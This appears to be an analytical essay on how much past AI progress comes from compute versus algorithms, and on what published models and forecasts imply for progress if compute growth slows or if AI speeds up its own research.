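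In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the general index sped up from about 8 to 15 points a year in April 2024, five months before o1 appeared, while METR's measure sped up in October. A jump in performance can make a change of slope look earlier than it was. Suppose that the index jumped by 3 points in September 2024 and then rose by 15 points a year. A continuous line with one bend, fitted to this data, has to steepen before the jump. The new trend, extended backwards, meets the old one 3 / (15 − 8) = 0.43 years earlier, in April. The early date is therefore compatible with reasoning models as the cause, but also with a cause that began before them.

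Epoch AI acknowledges that "reasoning" covers several changes that arrived within a few months: more computation per answer, more reinforcement learning, and models that write out their reasoning. The fitted lines measure only the combined effect of these changes. Ord's split suggests that much of the initial jump would disappear if the models' answers were equally long, but it compares only one pair of models and does not show why later reasoning models improved faster.

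The fourth measure did not accelerate. It comes from WeirdML, a programming test that gives a model five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions, whereas the other three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers. If so, the benefit of reasoning models depends on the task and the harness. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a real acceleration.

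## From past shares to forecasts

Even if an analyst correctly attributes half of past AI progress to compute, the rate of progress could be far from half its past level once compute stops growing.

Suppose compute C, algorithms A and performance all rise from 1 to 10 and stay equal throughout. Three formulas for performance fit this history exactly, because each gives C when C = A: the average, (C + A) / 2; the geometric mean, √(C × A); and the harmonic mean, 2CA / (C + A). Swapping C and A doesn't change the result of any of these formulas, so the Shapley rule and the continuous method both give each factor half the credit in all three cases.

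| Formula | Share of the gain if only A had risen | Interaction, share of the rise in levels | Performance if C then stays at 10 and A rises to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 50% | 0% | 55 |
| Geometric mean | 24% | 52% | 32 |
| Harmonic mean | 9% | 82% | 18 |

The last column would be 100 in every row if C also rose to 100. With the harmonic mean, performance cannot exceed 20 while C stays at 10, however good the algorithms become.

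The formulas differ in the elasticity of substitution between C and A, which is infinite for the average, 1 for the geometric mean and 0.5 for the harmonic mean. The history contains no information about it, because the ratio of C to A never changed. (This is an easy case of the problem that Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez analysed in 1978.)

The 50 per cent share predicts growth just after compute stops increasing. If A rises from 10 to 11 while C stays at 10, performance reaches 10.50, 10.49 or 10.48, so growth roughly halves under all three formulas. But by the time A reaches 100, performance is growing at 91 per cent of its old rate with the average, 50 per cent with the geometric mean and 9 per cent with the harmonic mean. The first months of a real slowdown would therefore give little evidence about which formula was right.

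The choice of formula matters even more in an appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. It compares the usual formula for AI capability, A × T, where T is training compute, with

capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two numbers. If A and T have always been equal, both formulas give T². If T then stops at 10 while A rises to 100, capability goes from 100 to 1,000 under the first formula and stays at 100 under the second, because the new algorithms are of no use without more compute.

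### Would algorithms keep improving?

The discussion so far has assumed that A keeps rising after C stops, but a slowdown in compute could also slow algorithmic progress. Some gains appear only at scale, as with the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. According to an estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, final training runs used only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments used the rest. Small experiments cannot always replace large ones. In a quote in Epoch AI's newsletter post, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, says that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

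On the opposing view, researchers could manage with little extra compute if they chose their experiments more carefully and ran more of them on small models. Automated researchers could do much of that work. The appendix with the two formulas also suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms for large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. With a fixed compute budget, they would have reason to look for algorithms that improve small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Better data, such as better tasks for reinforcement learning, might also compensate for limited compute.

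Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI post, thinks that such gains are probably hard to find, because otherwise researchers would have found them already. He expects compute to be a strong bottleneck, but gives roughly a 15 per cent chance that automated research would produce something like a 100,000-fold software gain within a year.

Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) attributes most progress in the preceding two years to algorithms. It argues that a model trained with GPT-4's compute and 2025 methods would not be much worse than that year's leading models. If so, developers did not need much larger training runs to make that progress. But they found the new methods while their compute for experiments was growing, so we cannot tell from this history how many they would have found without that growth.

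An experiment by METR gives some direct evidence on automated research. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at around $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents' result comes from a single run on one task, and later models may do better.

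### Can research labour replace compute?

The dispute turns partly on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and research compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If the two inputs are good substitutes, firms should have shifted heavily towards compute. For firms that minimise costs,

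log (research compute / staff) = constant + σ × log (wage / price of compute)

where σ is the elasticity. The regression gives 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily.

In a second version, Whitfill and Wu count the number of large experiments a firm can run instead of its raw compute. As models grow, a realistic test needs more compute, so the same research compute is enough for fewer tests. Accounting for this adds training compute to the right-hand side of the regression, and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is compatible with zero. With an elasticity of zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

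If the two inputs have equal weight and compute stays fixed, ten times the labour would raise research effort 4.6-fold under the first estimate of σ and not at all if σ is zero. Whitfill and Wu do not think their data can settle which version is right. Compute became cheaper as training runs grew larger, so adding training compute to the regression removes much of the variation that identified σ.

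The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That ratio is hard to reconcile with the estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in the same year. A wrong ratio would matter only if the true one changed over time, and nobody knows whether it did. In the second version, the assumption puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the regression's R-squared of 0.98 is not impressive. The assumption also implies, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, that the number of large experiments never changed.

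### Forecasts with slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from a model in which experiments limit research. In their model, METR's time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of algorithms, A, and A improves according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Slower compute growth therefore reduces both factors. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, the time horizon eventually grows half as fast too.

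This differs from a forecast based on past shares. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2- to 37-fold. Training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. On the log scale, algorithms account for 46 per cent of their combined growth. The table compares the long-run effects of a slowdown.

| Assumption about algorithms | Loss of horizon growth if compute growth halves | Loss if compute stops growing |
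|---|---|---|
| They improve at the old rate | 27% | 54% |
| They depend on experiments and human researchers | about 45% | about 90% |
| They depend on experiments alone | 50% | 100% |

The 45 per cent comes from extending the model with the number of researchers growing as before, and the 90 per cent comes from extending the same formula to a complete stop. The past share is 46 per cent in all three rows.

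The full effect would take time. If E suddenly stopped growing, the equation implies that after t years the growth rate of A would be g / (1 + βgt), where g is the old rate. With β equal to 1, algorithmic improvement would slow from 3.5-fold a year to about 1.7-fold a year after one year and 1.3-fold after three. Over those three years, algorithms would improve 4.8-fold instead of 43-fold. For a partial slowdown, Whitfill and colleagues expect most of the adjustment to take months. Redwood Research guesses that AI progress would slow two or three years after compute does, and that the slowdown in compute might begin by about 2029, when money or chip factories run short.

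To forecast when AI will be able to complete longer tasks, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research and training compute for 2018 to 2025 from tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For later years, they used press reports of the company's own spending projections to 2030, which imply that compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. In a simple extrapolation of past horizons, AI reaches a 50 per cent success rate on month-long tasks in 2029. With slower compute growth, it does so in 2033. For an 80 per cent success rate, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because less of the progress they require happens before the slowdown.

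The forecast also depends on each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplying the time horizon by the same factor. To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope accounted for 91 per cent of the variation within families and tests, and for 95 per cent after an adjustment for how efficiently each model's compute was split between model size and training data. Most of the time horizons in this test were inferred from other benchmarks rather than measured directly. The points also level off slightly at the top, and a curve fits them a little better than a straight line. With that curve, the forecast delay for week-long tasks is seven years instead of two.

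This test supports the link between compute and the time horizon when methods stay the same. It does not test the assumption that algorithms depend only on experiments. That assumption produces the extra slowdown and, as Whitfill and colleagues say, rules out rapid progress through software alone. They make it mainly because it is plausible and simplifies the link between compute and horizons. Past data cannot test it, because compute and horizons have both grown steadily since 2019 and we have not seen what happens when one of them slows.

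METR's newer measurements also cast doubt on the constant rate. They show a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, compared with 196 days for 2019 to 2025. If horizons began growing faster while compute did not, the proportional rule fails, but it could still hold if experimental compute also grew faster. In either case, the forecast dates are probably based on too slow a trend.

### The same share in an opposite forecast

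*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the 46 per cent share from the same study to examine whether software progress could accelerate indefinitely with fixed compute and a fixed number of human researchers. In Tadepalli's model, this can happen only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, which Tadepalli infers from the growth of time horizons. Efficiency is the amount of research that AI can do with a given amount of compute.

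To calculate capability, Tadepalli multiplies past horizon growth by 0.46, the algorithmic share, which removes the part due to compute. This assumes that software would have achieved the algorithmic part of past growth even at fixed compute. But Whitfill and colleagues derived the number from a model in which algorithms stop improving steadily when experiments stop growing. The same share is therefore used in one forecast where exponential progress ends if compute stops growing, and in another where progress may explode without more compute.

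In Tadepalli's model, each condition holds if its ratio of progress to growth in research input exceeds 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both conditions hold in 49 per cent of simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure is only the share of draws from ranges chosen to span the published evidence. Tadepalli also cautions that the data are noisy and describe past AI development. The model leaves out compute for experiments. Uncertainty about the 46 per cent share accounts for only about 1 per cent of the uncertainty in the outcome, because the efficiency condition is usually the harder one to meet.

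The rate of efficiency progress contributes 45 per cent. Tadepalli's figure for it, 0.92 in logs per year, is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the falling price of running models. Another of the four estimates includes only the algorithmic gains that do not depend on scale, which are 0.09 a year. An analyst who thought only those gains would continue at fixed compute would get a ratio of about 0.1 instead of 1.07. However, that estimate concerns the cost of training, while the relevant input to the model is the cost of running AI researchers, which could fall even if training made no progress.

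The model also needs an elasticity of substitution between research tasks. No direct estimate exists, so Tadepalli borrows 0.61 from a model of economic growth and tries values from 0 to 0.83.

### Has AI already sped up its own development?

AI assistance has recently become a possible cause of faster progress, alongside staff, compute and data. Anthropic has set a threshold for AI's contribution that is met only if AI causes a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Acceleration from hiring more researchers or buying more chips would not count.

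A faster trend is therefore not enough to meet the criterion. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic fitted trends to its own version of Epoch AI's capability index. With a break at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. But the scores had followed a straight line until one model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored well above it. Unusually large compute for a single model, or one good idea from a human researcher, could produce such a jump.

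Steady growth in staff and compute cannot explain a change in slope, because the old slope already includes its effect. To separate AI's contribution, an analyst must check whether staff or compute began to grow faster around the break, then estimate what the slope would have been with those inputs but without AI assistance. No capability index measures that hypothetical slope. Anthropic judged in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model did not cross the threshold and was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers.

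Anthropic's staff have estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive, which may look like more than enough for a doubling. The model used by Whitfill and colleagues shows why it may not be. Their extension gives researchers' labour a weight of 0.67 and experiments the rest. If twice the research effort produces algorithmic progress twice as fast, fourfold productivity speeds it up by 4^0.67, or about 2.5-fold. With algorithms responsible for 46 per cent of progress and compute growing as before, the overall pace rises by a factor of

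0.54 + 0.46 × 2.5 ≈ 1.7

Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would take about a 5.6-fold gain in researchers' productivity. A one-time gain would speed up progress only temporarily, because in this model the long-run growth of algorithms depends on how fast research effort grows. To keep the pace doubled, AI would have to keep making researchers more productive.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates how large that continuing gain would have to be. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. With compute and human labour fixed, progress accelerates by itself if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

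return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability

The first number is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research inputs. The paper estimates that both grow threefold a year, so this number is 1. The third is about 6.5, based on the relationship between compute and Epoch AI's index and assuming that better algorithms raise capability exactly as extra compute does. The second number must then exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

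For comparison, the authors spread the fourfold productivity figure, which they consider very likely too high, over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. That gives about 9 per cent a point. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but seems to be getting stronger. An average over 16 points may understate the effect of the most recent points.

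The 15 per cent threshold depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and research inputs still grow threefold, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. But technical workers in a METR survey reported productivity gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains come to 2 to 4 per cent a point, below both thresholds.
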